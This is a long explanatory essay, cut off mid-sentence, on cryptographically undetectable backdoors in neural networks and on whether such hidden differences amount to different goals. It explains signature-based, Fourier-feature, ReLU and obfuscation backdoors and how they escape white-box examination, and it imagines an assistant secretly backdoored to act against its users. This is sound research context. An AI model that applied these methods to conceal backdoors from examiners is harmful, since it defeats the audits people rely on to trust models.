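# Undetectable backdoors and computationally hidden differences between AI models

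## What does it mean that two AI models cannot be told apart in practice?

An undetectable backdoor is a planted property of an AI model that lets whoever holds a secret key change the model's output on inputs of their choice. Nobody without the key can feasibly find it. Security researchers had been planting and hunting backdoors in neural networks for some years, but by "undetectable" they usually meant little more than that current detectors missed them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined the word mathematically and proved that backdoors meeting the definition exist, provided that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Some of these backdoors stay hidden even from an examiner who can read every number in the network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a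 stricter standard that also limits what examiners with unlimited computing power can detect.

Suppose two models differ only by a backdoor that no feasible inquiry can find. Whether they differ in their goals is not a question for cryptography alone. People often describe AI systems by what they believe and want, and philosophers have begun to ask how literally to take such descriptions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026), for example, examines whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Stating the question about backdoors properly requires vocabulary from both philosophy and the theory of efficient computation, and few readers will know both. Aaronson (2011) remarked in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the theory of what computers can compute at all had influenced philosophy deeply, while the theory of what they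 can compute efficiently had influenced it much less.

### Models, backdoors and keys

A trained neural network is a function that maps an input, such as a loan application, to an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". The network's layout of layers and connections, together with a long list of numbers called weights, completely determines this function. Anyone who has the layout and the weights can compute the output for any single input, but there can be far too many inputs to compute them all. An application form with 256 yes-or-no entries can be filled in 2²⁵⁶ ways, a number with 78 digits, so even the network's owner will only ever see its outputs for a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

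Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications it withheld from the firm. That check is easy, but it tests only common kinds of input. A dishonest firm could build the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, always gets it approved. The firm could then charge customers to "clean" their applications.

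Their formal definition splits such a backdoor into two algorithms. *Backdoor* is a training procedure that uses the data, as honest training does, and returns a classifier h and a secret key. *Activate* takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′, called a trigger, on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. If the two answers are written as +1 and −1, then h(x′) = −h(x), and the distance between x and x′ must stay below a fixed bound. Producing triggers requires the key. This requirement distinguishes triggers from adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from correctly classified ones but get the wrong answer. Ordinary classifiers often have adversarial examples, and any outsider may find them by chance or by searching.

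How well a backdoor hides depends on what the examiner can see. An examiner with black-box access can only submit queries and read the answers, while one with white-box access has the full description of the model, including its weights. That description determines everything about how the model behaves, but a backdoor may still stay hidden because the examiner may be unable to extract the relevant information. Similarly, a 600-digit product of two large primes determines those primes, but someone who has the number may have no way of finding them.

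### Efficient algorithms, negligible chances and hard problems

The method children learn at school takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. The fastest method Aaronson could cite for the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which grows far faster. Computer scientists generalise this contrast by calling an algorithm efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n⁵. The algorithm may make random choices.

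Aaronson concedes that the boundary looks odd in places. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, yet the first would finish sooner on any input shorter than about thirty trillion symbols. He defends the convention by pointing out that an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm remains efficient, and that the choice of machine hardly ever changes which problems can be solved efficiently, though quantum computers may be an important exception. Also, most of the polynomial algorithms that people discover are usable in practice, and most of the exponential ones are not. So "no efficient test exists" is an idealisation of "nobody can carry out a test", and a good one in most cases, but the two claims are not identical.

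Efficient algorithms may make random choices, so they can succeed by luck, and the theory needs a threshold below which a chance of success is ignored. A probability that depends on n is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. Goldreich (1987), in *Randomness, Interactive Proofs and Zero-Knowledge*, justifies this threshold by explaining that an event with negligible probability remains unlikely even when an efficient experimenter repeats the attempt a polynomial number of times. For example, when n = 100, an experimenter might make n³, or a million, attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance of any success is below 10⁻²⁴. If each succeeds with probability 1/n², or one in ten thousand, the expected number of successes is about a hundred.

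These two notions are enough to define the one-way function, the basic object of modern cryptography. A function f is one-way if some efficient algorithm computes f(x) from x, but every efficient algorithm given f(x) for a randomly chosen x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. The popular candidates are based on factoring, on the discrete logarithm (recovering an exponent from the result of a modular power) and on decoding random error-correcting codes. Because x is chosen at random, a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on nearly all of its inputs. Many problems have some hard instances that nobody knows how to produce on demand, and those are useless for hiding anything.

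The existence of one-way functions is a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely believed claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. It is generic because any one-way function would make it true. Other hardness assumptions concern one particular problem, such as finding the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). If a theorem assumes that a particular problem is hard, its guarantee is lost once someone finds an efficient algorithm for that problem, even if other one-way functions still exist. Every result about computational hiding is therefore conditional, and the reader has to check which assumption it depends on.

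### Two meanings of "indistinguishable"

Consider two random procedures. For each size n, one of them produces an output Xₙ and the other an output Yₙ, and each output is a finite string of bits, which may encode a neural network. A test A receives a single string and returns 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap between how often it returns 1 on strings from one source and how often it does so on strings from the other:

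advantage of A = |Pr(A(Xₙ) = 1) − Pr(A(Yₙ) = 1)|

The probability is over both the procedure's random choices and the test's coin tosses. The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test A and every positive polynomial p, the advantage is below 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n (Goldreich, 2000, *Pseudorandomness*). That is, every efficient test has a negligible advantage.

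Statistical indistinguishability leaves out the word "efficient". Its measure is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all possible strings s and halves the sum:

distance(X, Y) = ½ Σ |Pr(X = s) − Pr(Y = s)|

Two procedures are statistically indistinguishable if this distance is negligible in n. The distance equals the largest advantage any test can reach, however long it runs, because the best possible test returns 1 on every string that X produces more often than Y does. Suppose one procedure produces one of three files, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another produces the same three with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The distance is ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. If a fair coin toss decides which procedure supplies a file, an examiner can identify the source with probability at most ½ + ½ × 0.1, or 55 per cent, even with unlimited computing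 power.

In Goldreich's 1987 survey, two distributions are equal if they give every string the same probability, statistically close if they give every set of strings about the same probability, and computationally indistinguishable if they give about the same probability to every set that an efficient algorithm can recognise. Statistical closeness therefore implies computational indistinguishability. The converse fails when the distributions differ noticeably only on sets that no efficient algorithm can recognise, and most of modern cryptography depends on such cases.

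Both notions relate procedures for producing models, not two particular files. If two model files differ in one byte, an ordinary file comparison finds the difference at once. A single fixed file cannot be undetectable in itself either, because there is a fast program with that file's contents and the correct verdict on it built in. Goldreich similarly observes that, for any single input length, some machine inverts a one-way function quickly because its designer stored all the answers in it. The definitions therefore refer to infinitely many sizes and to outputs drawn at random.

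Goldwasser and colleagues apply the computational definition to learning. Honest training on given data yields a random model, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights. The backdooring procedure, on the same data, yields a random model and a key, which stays with its owner. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every distribution of data, the models from the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable. The bank then has no feasible method whose verdict on the classifier depends noticeably on whether the firm was honest, though it could still learn the truth from a confession or a stolen key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* replaces the computational condition with one on the total variation distance between complete white-box descriptions of the models, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help the bank.

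### A generator with a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator shows how much the two notions can differ. It is an efficient deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. A generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits has at most one output per seed, so at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. There are 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits, so the outputs make up at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ share of them, about three parts in 10³⁹.

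Suppose an examiner receives a 256-bit string and wants to know whether it came from the generator or from 256 fair coin tosses. One test is to run the generator on every seed and return 1 if the string ever appears. This test always returns 1 on a string from the generator, and it returns 1 on a random string with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Its advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, so the total variation distance between the two sources is close to its maximum of 1.

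At a rate of 10¹⁸ seeds a second, the full search takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds, or 10¹³ years, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. A search stopped after a year covers about one seed in ten trillion and gives an advantage of roughly that size. A search running since the Big Bang would give an advantage of about a tenth of one per cent.

The length of this search doesn't show that the generator is good. A bad generator that writes its seed twice also has 2¹²⁸ outputs, and trying all its seeds would take just as long, but anyone can expose it immediately by comparing the two halves of the string. A good generator has no such shortcut, including ones that nobody has thought of. Nobody can check every possible shortcut, so cryptographers argue by reduction, showing that any efficient test that exposed the generator would yield an efficient solution to a problem they assume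 to be hard.

Goldreich gives a proof that illustrates the method. It starts with a generator that turns 128 bits into 129 and assumes that no efficient test can distinguish its output from random bits. The proof runs this generator on a seed, sets aside the last bit of the result, and feeds the other 128 back in, repeating until 256 bits have been set aside. To show that this longer string is also indistinguishable from random in this sense, the proof uses a chain of 257 procedures. The first takes all 256 bits from the repeated generator, the last takes them all from coin tosses, and each step along the chain replaces one more generated bit with a coin toss. If a test could distinguish the first procedure from the last with advantage ε, it would distinguish some pair of neighbours with advantage at least ε/256. But neighbours differ by a single use of the original generator, so a test that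 distinguishes them also breaks that generator, contrary to the assumption. Proofs about hidden backdoors follow the same logic, with a model in place of the string.

Good generators, including the one-bit generator, exist if and only if one-way functions do. One direction is easy to prove for a generator that doubles the length of its seed: if the generator is good, it is itself a one-way function. Suppose an efficient algorithm could often recover a suitable seed from an output. An examiner could then run it on any string, feed the proposed seed to the generator, and check whether the string comes back. The check would often succeed on the generator's outputs and almost never on random strings, so the generator would not be good. The opposite direction, building a generator from any one-way function, is much harder.

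The numbers for 128 bits do not follow from the theorems, which hold for all sufficiently large n and so imply nothing about n = 128 in particular. Goldreich notes that one can develop the theory for fixed lengths, though the statements become clumsier. In practice, cryptographers choose a size at which the best known attack is infeasible, and trust that no one will find a much better one.

The search through the seeds is intractable but not undecidable. It eventually ends and gives the right answer, except on the rare random string that happens to match an output. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that the general question of whether a mathematical statement has a proof in a given formal system is undecidable. Aaronson recalls a 1956 letter in which Gödel asked John von Neumann about a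 bounded version, whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can decide this by trying all of the roughly 2ⁿ candidates, but for n = 1,000 the universe would decay before it finished. A question about a computationally hidden backdoor resembles Gödel's bounded one, because a procedure exists that would answer it correctly, but nobody will ever complete it.

Goldreich concludes from such cases that whether something is random depends on the observer's computing power. This is a philosophical claim, and evaluating it requires the terms philosophers use for questions without a known answer.

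### Ignorance and the absence of a fact

A question is epistemically indeterminate when it has an answer that we do not or cannot know. Other questions may be metaphysically indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact for even the best inquiry to discover.

*Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams, 2017) gives two examples that differ in just this respect, the first taken from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. In the first, a voter suspects that she promised at a lively party to support Mary in an election. She remembers saying that she would vote for Mary, but not whether she actually promised. This is epistemic indeterminacy, because she either promised or did not, and she could find out which from a recording of the evening. In the second, she remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous, and she was neither clearly sober enough to bind herself nor clearly too drunk to. A recording would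 add nothing to what she already knows, and what she knows does not settle whether she promised, so there seems to be no fact about whether she did.

Saying more than "looks like" would mean taking sides, because philosophers disagree about borderline cases. Williams (2008), in *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, sets out the main diagnoses using a bluish-green chair. Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary between blue and not blue but that nobody can know where it is, so they consider even the borderline promise a case of ignorance. Others hold that the chair has a definite shade but the meaning of "blue" doesn't settle whether the word applies, so the gap is in language. A third group allows that the world itself can be unsettled, regardless of what we know or say about it. Their favourite example is the open future, since perhaps nothing in the present state of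 the world or in its laws fixes whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow.

The disagreement matters for AI models because "want" may be as loose a word as "blue". If nothing settles whether a model wants something, the reason may lie in the model or in the word. Unlike ignorance, neither problem could be resolved by inspecting the model further. Williams also warns that nobody has shown that the three diagnoses cover every possibility or exclude one another. There may be another kind of indeterminacy, but anyone who proposes one has to say how it differs from those already listed.

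Whether a model's goals could be indeterminate depends on what it takes to have goals. Many philosophers are representationalists, who hold that believing something is, in the central cases, having an inner representation with that content that plays the right part in thought and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Belief* (2006) tests this view with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who arrives on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. We know almost nothing about what goes on inside his head, yet it still seems natural to say he has beliefs about filing deadlines and field goals. Philosophers who trust that reaction think belief is primarily a matter of the pattern in what a being does and would do, and that its inner workings matter because they support that pattern.

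Interpretationism, a leading view of this kind, holds that the best overall interpretation of a system fixes what the system believes and wants. Byrne's *Interpretivism*, which uses another name for the view, finds it in Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On his statement of it, a subject believes something exactly when an ideal interpreter, suitably informed, would be disposed to attribute that belief to the subject. The interpreter must not start out knowing the subject's beliefs, or the claim would be empty. One interpretation is better than another largely because it makes the subject more reasonable. Pautz's review of J. Robert G. Williams's 2020 book *The Metaphysics of Representation* gives the example of Sally, who dodges a flying rock. She might believe the rock is coming at her and want to avoid pain, or she might want the pain and believe that stepping aside will magically draw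 the rock towards her. Both interpretations predict that she will step aside, but the first is correct because it makes her far more rational. Where two interpretations tie for best, an interpretationist can say that there is no fact about which is right, and Byrne reports that Dennett and Davidson both accept some indeterminacy of this sort. David Lewis, whom philosophers often place in the same tradition, asked instead how the physical facts about a person determine the person's beliefs and desires, leaving aside how anyone could find them out.

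Byrne insists that the view is unfinished until someone specifies the interpreter's knowledge and powers, which matter a great deal for hidden backdoors. Suppose there are two AI assistants, one trained honestly and one with a backdoor that is computationally undetectable even to a white-box examiner. No test that anyone without the key can feasibly run will show which is which, but the holder of the key can make the backdoored one act against its users at will. An interpreter with unlimited computing power could find the difference and take it into account, but one with a feasible amount could not. If the assistants' goals depend on what the unlimited interpreter would say, our failure to see a difference in goals may simply be ignorance. If they depend on what feasible interpreters could say, there may be no difference in goals, even though the weights differ. It remains an open question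 whether a difference that only infeasible computation could reveal is a case of ordinary ignorance, a real absence of fact, or something else.

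## Which backdoors have been proved undetectable, and to whom?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved several theorems about undetectable backdoors. The theorems differ in what the examiner may inspect, what hardness assumption they require, and what the backdoor lets the key holder do. Deciding whether a hidden difference between two models is real first requires knowing what these backdoors hide and from whom.

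If honest training usually yields an accurate loan classifier, an undetectably backdoored one must be accurate too, because otherwise the bank could tell them apart by checking their accuracy. Triggers therefore have to be extremely rare among real applications. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker form of undetectability, in which the examiner sees only summary statistics such as the error rate, but they design their backdoors to evade examiners who can do much more.

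### A backdoor that checks signatures

The simplest backdoor is a password. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that checks the least significant digits of its input for a secret string. If the string is there, the classifier gives whatever answer the user has encoded next to it, and otherwise it works normally. Someone who can only query the model will almost never guess a long password. But anyone who reads the model can learn the password, because it is written there, and anyone who sees a single input containing it can learn it too.

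Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key can sign messages, and anyone can check a message's signature with the public verification key. The scheme is secure if an efficient forger without the signing key has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of the forger's choice. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

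The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer set by one particular bit of the message, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. The backdoor's key is the signing key, and whoever holds it can turn any input into a trigger by changing at most the n bits of the signature and the one bit that sets the answer. For a 512-bit signature in an input of a million bits, that is about one bit in 2,000.

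Suppose an efficient examiner who can only submit queries distinguishes this classifier from the original with advantage ε. The two classifiers agree on every input without a valid signature, so with probability at least ε, one of the examiner's queries contains a valid signature. A forger could run the examiner's procedure, check each query with the public verification key, and pick out that signature. Since efficient forgers have only a negligible chance of success, ε must be negligible.

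This argument works for any classifier and any training procedure, and it requires only that one-way functions exist. It also proves more than black-box undetectability, because even a forger who can read the whole backdoored classifier, including the verification key, cannot find an input on which it differs from the original.

The bank might catch some customers with "cleaned" applications and compare them with the originals. If the backdoor used a password, one such pair would be enough for the bank to make its own triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggers doesn't help in making new ones. Their definition compares two outsiders who both have the backdoored model, only one of whom can request triggers for any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if that outsider is at most negligibly more likely than the other to produce an adversarial example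 that wasn't among the triggers received. The definition uses a comparison because the original classifier may have plenty of adversarial examples that anyone can find, so it can't require that outsiders be unable to produce them.

To prove that the signature backdoor meets this definition, Goldwasser and colleagues show how the second outsider can imitate the first. The second outsider generates a fresh pair of keys, replaces the model's verification key with the new one, and can then make any number of triggers for the altered model. The second outsider uses these triggers to follow the first one's procedure. Any new adversarial example that results cannot contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must exploit an ordinary weakness of the original classifier, which the unaltered model shares, so the first outsider's triggers were no help in finding it.

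In the extreme case where honest training yields classifiers with no adversarial examples, every input to the backdoored classifier has a trigger close by, but no efficient outsider can find any of these triggers.

*Lecture 16* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) notes that an examiner with the model's weights could find the backdoor by inspecting the signature check directly. Honest training on loan data would not produce such a check, so an examiner who finds one knows that the model has a backdoor, but still cannot use it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for one lattice-based signature scheme, the check fits into a network only four layers deep. Such a network looks more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that the check would escape notice.

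Someone with the weights and unlimited computing power could also find the triggers, by trying every possible signature against the verification key. An examiner who can only submit queries would need an unlimited number of them as well as unlimited computing power, because a feasible number of queries will almost never include a valid signature, so the answers will contain almost no information about the backdoor.

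### Tampering only with the random draws

To hide a backdoor from an examiner who sees every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues chose a learning method in which many of the weights are random anyway. The method, called random Fourier features, comes from a 2007 paper by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht. The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit i has a list of weights gᵢ, one for each entry of the input x, and it computes

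cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ·x is the sum of the input's entries, each multiplied by its weight, and bᵢ is a random offset. The weights gᵢ come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and never change. Training sets only how much each hidden unit counts in a final weighted sum, and the classifier outputs that sum's sign, +1 or −1.

A dishonest firm can tamper only with the draw of the weights gᵢ and otherwise follow this procedure exactly, using the data the bank supplies. It draws a secret list of numbers s, which serves as the key. It then draws the weights from a distribution that looks Gaussian but makes gᵢ·s land very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 3.5, in every hidden unit. The firm can turn any input x into a trigger by adding the key to get x + s.

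Suppose one hidden unit computes cos(2π × 0.1), about 0.81, on some application, and that gᵢ·s = 3.5 for this unit. On the trigger, the unit computes cos(2π × 3.6), about −0.81, because adding s shifts the cosine by three and a half turns, and the half turn reverses its sign. The sign reverses in every hidden unit and for every input, so the weighted sum changes sign and the classifier reverses its answer.

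In practice gᵢ·s is only close to a half-integer, and the small errors add up. The theorem therefore assumes that the weighted sum is never too close to zero. If some inputs violate this assumption, the guarantee still holds for the others.

The weights of each hidden unit define a point in a space with one dimension for each entry of the input. Without a backdoor, these points form a round, fuzzy cloud, but a backdoor splits the cloud into thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that the layers are visible from only one direction, which is kept secret.

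The layers are also very close together. If the key has 100 non-zero entries, its length in this construction is 20 and the layers are 1/20 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction. Even along the secret direction, the weights have almost the same average and spread as weights without a backdoor, so detectors that look for directions in which the data vary unusually would find nothing.

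The belief that nobody can find the direction rests on the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced. A solver receives many pairs, each containing a Gaussian vector y and a number z between 0 and 1. Either every z is random, or every z is the fractional part of y·s plus a little noise, where the secret s is the same for every pair. The solver must decide which. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, and cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists. The backdoored weights are, in effect, the vectors y whose z is close to one half.

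A short reduction extends the result from weights to whole models. If an examiner could distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, anyone with a list of vectors of unknown origin could use them as the weights gᵢ, train the rest of the network honestly, and show the examiner the result. Gaussian vectors would yield an honest model and pancake vectors a backdoored one, so the examiner's verdict would reveal where the vectors came from. The argument holds even if the examiner sees all the weights, the training data and the firm's random draws. It also holds however the firm trains the final layer, so methods designed to make classifiers robust do not protect against the backdoor. Proof of correct training would not protect a bank either, unless the proof also covered the random draws.

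The firm will want triggers that stay close to the original input. For any constant c, the theorem covers keys that change only d^(1/c) of an input's d entries. But the proof then relies on a lattice problem being hard in d^(1/c) dimensions rather than d. If d is 10,000 and c is 4, the key changes ten entries, and lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy. The theorem is still true, because d^(1/c) eventually exceeds any bound as d grows, but it doesn't show that the backdoor is undetectable at that size.

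Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Every trigger uses the same shift, so anyone who sees one trigger and the original input can subtract the input from the trigger to get the key.

An examiner with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor without any trigger, by trying every possible s, to some fine precision, and checking whether gᵢ·s is close to a half-integer in every hidden unit. With honest weights, a given s brings gᵢ·s within 0.01 of a half-integer in about 2 per cent of hidden units. The probability of this happening in all of 1,000 units is 0.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹. With enough hidden units, an honest network will therefore almost certainly have no candidate s that passes, while a backdoored one will have at least one. The total variation distance between the two sources of models is then close to 1, as in the pseudorandom generator example.

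### Hiding extra variance in a ReLU network

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box construction, with ReLU units, to show that the approach is not limited to cosines. ReLU units are far more common in practice. Each one outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The network again has a single layer of hidden units with random Gaussian weights. It averages their outputs and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold.

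This time the firm picks a secret direction with few non-zero entries and gives the weights a variance of 1 + θ along it, slightly more than the variance of 1 that honest weights have. To make a trigger, it adds a multiple of the secret direction to the input. The weighted sums then spread out more, and because ReLU units set the negative ones to zero, the average output rises above the threshold. The backdoor can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse.

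Finding the secret direction is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA). In the detection version, the task is to tell whether a set of samples is plain Gaussian or has extra variance along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries. The extra variance must be small enough for detection to be hard. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) give an explicit limit, which rises with the number of non-zero entries and falls with the number of samples, because more samples make the extra variance easier to detect.

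The evidence that Sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem. Each pair of n points is linked with probability one half, and someone may then have secretly chosen k of the points and linked them all to one another. Deciding whether this happened appears infeasible when k is much smaller than the square root of n, although nobody has proved this.

If the network has enough hidden units, an examiner with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor by checking every possible set of non-zero entries in the secret direction for extra variance. When the input has 10,000 entries and the secret direction has 100 non-zero ones, there are more than 10²⁴¹ sets to check.

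The guarantee here is weaker than for the Fourier construction. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. For example, it might shrink only as fast as 1/√n. An advantage of that size would be useless to an examiner of one large model, but because of it the construction does not strictly satisfy the definition of computational indistinguishability.

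### What the key adds

A backdoor makes a difference to behaviour only if its key lets the holder do something others cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their keys do this, because triggers can be much closer to the original input than natural adversarial examples are. For an input with d entries, they estimate that natural adversarial examples are about √d away, while a trigger can be d^ε away for a small ε.

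The figure of √d comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues derive it for strings of bits from an inequality due to Michel Talagrand. If a classifier gets 1 per cent of random 10,000-bit strings wrong, then at least 98 per cent of all such strings are within 300 bit flips (three times √10,000) of one it gets wrong. This distance is an upper limit, so the nearest mistake could be much closer. The result also doesn't show how hard these mistakes are to find.

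Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that, in the Fourier construction, anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa record this objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial examples its key provides with the best that any efficient outsider can produce. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage, and the Fourier backdoor's strength is below 1.

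A short calculation suggests why. For honest Gaussian weights, if someone shifts the input by a distance r in any direction, the correlation between a hidden unit's old and new outputs is e^(−2π²r²). At r = 0.5 this is below 1 per cent, so the classifier's answer after the shift may have little to do with its answer before. The keys in the Fourier construction are at least 2 long. If the real applications all lie within 0.5 of one another, this calculation matters less, but then an outsider can change a refused application into an approved one with a shift that is also shorter than the key.

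Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, report results that support the same conclusion. In the small networks of this kind that they built, with well-chosen settings, the real key reversed at least 99.8 per cent of the answers and a random false key reversed about 49 per cent. They reasonably take the second figure as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the right key. But an outsider who can query the model and wants to change one particular answer needs only one false key that works. If each false key has a 49 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that ten all fail is about 1 in 840.

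Those networks were not good classifiers even without a backdoor. In the main experiment, the honest and backdoored versions both classified about 69 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly. Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, and none could distinguish the two versions, but they caution that results from networks this small provide no evidence about whether the underlying problem is hard.

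A similar doubt applies to the ReLU construction. According to a formula in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, the average output of the hidden units in an honest network is proportional to the Euclidean length of the input, so anyone can raise the average by making the input longer. If an outsider adds λ to a positive entry of an input of length 1, the length becomes at least √(1 + λ²). A key holder who adds a shift of the same size along the secret direction raises the average roughly as much as a length of √(1 + (1 + θ)λ²) would. Since θ is at most 1 in their definition, the key holder's average is at most about √2 times the outsider's.

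So what do these white-box backdoors hide? In the Fourier case it is not the fact that small changes can reverse the classifier's answers, because that is true of honest networks as well and anyone can confirm it. The hidden fact is that one fixed shift reverses nearly all the answers at once:

h(x + s) = −h(x) for nearly every input x

An honest network almost certainly has no s that works like the planted one. The two classifiers therefore differ in behaviour as well as in weights, and the difference is a pattern across all inputs. Christ and Gunn's objection does not affect one practical use of this pattern. The firm can tell every customer in advance to make the same change, without looking at the application or querying the model, whereas an outsider has to query the model to find out which shifts work on which application.

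The same method can also hide a key that leaves the answer unchanged instead of reversing it. In the version that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present, gᵢ·s is close to a whole number, so adding s to an input takes each cosine through full turns and back to its old value. The inputs x and x + s then receive the same answer, even if they are very far apart. In the original version, adding the key twice also leaves the answer unchanged, because the answer reverses and then reverses back. In both versions, the firm has planted a symmetry of the whole function, which an examiner who knew s could confirm with a few queries.

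A classifier with the signature backdoor agrees with the original everywhere except on triggers, and no efficient outsider can find a trigger. If the original is robust, the secret key gives its holder a power to change answers that no one else has. Outsiders can already change a fragile classifier's answers in other ways, so there the key mostly lets its holder do so more reliably and choose the new answer. The difference between the backdoored classifier and the original is hidden only from people who cannot inspect the model's internals.

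Neither of Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions has both secrecy and a strength provably above 1. The statistically undetectable backdoors of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa have both, but for a different kind of adversarial example.

### Obfuscated and deeper networks

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They suggested looking at obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its code is very hard to understand. The best-studied version, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) gives the formal definition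 and lists candidate methods that may resist quantum computers. The guarantee does not cover two programs that differ on even one input, and a backdoored model differs from the original on its triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues judged that this kind of obfuscation was too weak by itself to give white-box undetectability.

Kalavasis and colleagues obtained both properties by also assuming that one-way functions exist and that honest firms, too, obfuscate their models before releasing them, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. No efficient examiner can then distinguish an obfuscated honest model from an obfuscated backdoored one. A bank that expected an ordinary trained network would see at once that it had received something else, but this would not show that the firm was dishonest. The theorem covers deep networks, and with a further assumption the method extends to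 language models. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and obfuscation of this kind is still far too slow for practical use.

Two papers from May 2026 deal with image classifiers that people actually use. Choudhary and colleagues prove that detecting their backdoor in a pre-trained classifier is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, so their guarantee has the same non-negligible advantage. They compare the backdoored model with a copy of the honest one with added random noise, because a single trained network has no known distribution to serve as a baseline. If the honest classifier separates its answers clearly enough, the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, and Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a sound detector must not flag it. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such noisy weights. An examiner who noticed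 the noise would have a reason for suspicion that the theorem does not address. Eggen and colleagues' own backdoor, for deep networks trained in the usual way, has no such artificial baseline, but they only conjecture that detecting it is intractable.

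## What if honest and backdoored models come from almost the same distribution?

An unlimited search would expose a firm that used the Fourier or ReLU backdoor, because each plants a pattern that honest training would almost never produce. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa instead plant a pattern that honest models of the same kind already contain, so even an unlimited search would reveal little about whether the firm planted a backdoor.

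### Different inputs, nearly equal outputs

Most of the backdoors described so far let a small change to the input reverse the answer. This one lets the key holder change the input while the output stays almost the same. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues call the resulting pairs semantic collisions and regard them as the dual of ordinary adversarial examples. Formally, two different inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding for a model M if

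‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

where the bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. The smaller δ is, the stronger the collision. A system that compares images by their outputs could wrongly treat a colliding pair as a match.

The theorem covers networks that satisfy three constraints. First, the opening layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers, which training never changes. It compresses the n numbers of the input into a smaller number m. Second, the remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink distances beyond fixed factors. If g is the function they compute, there must be positive numbers α and β such that, for all u and v,

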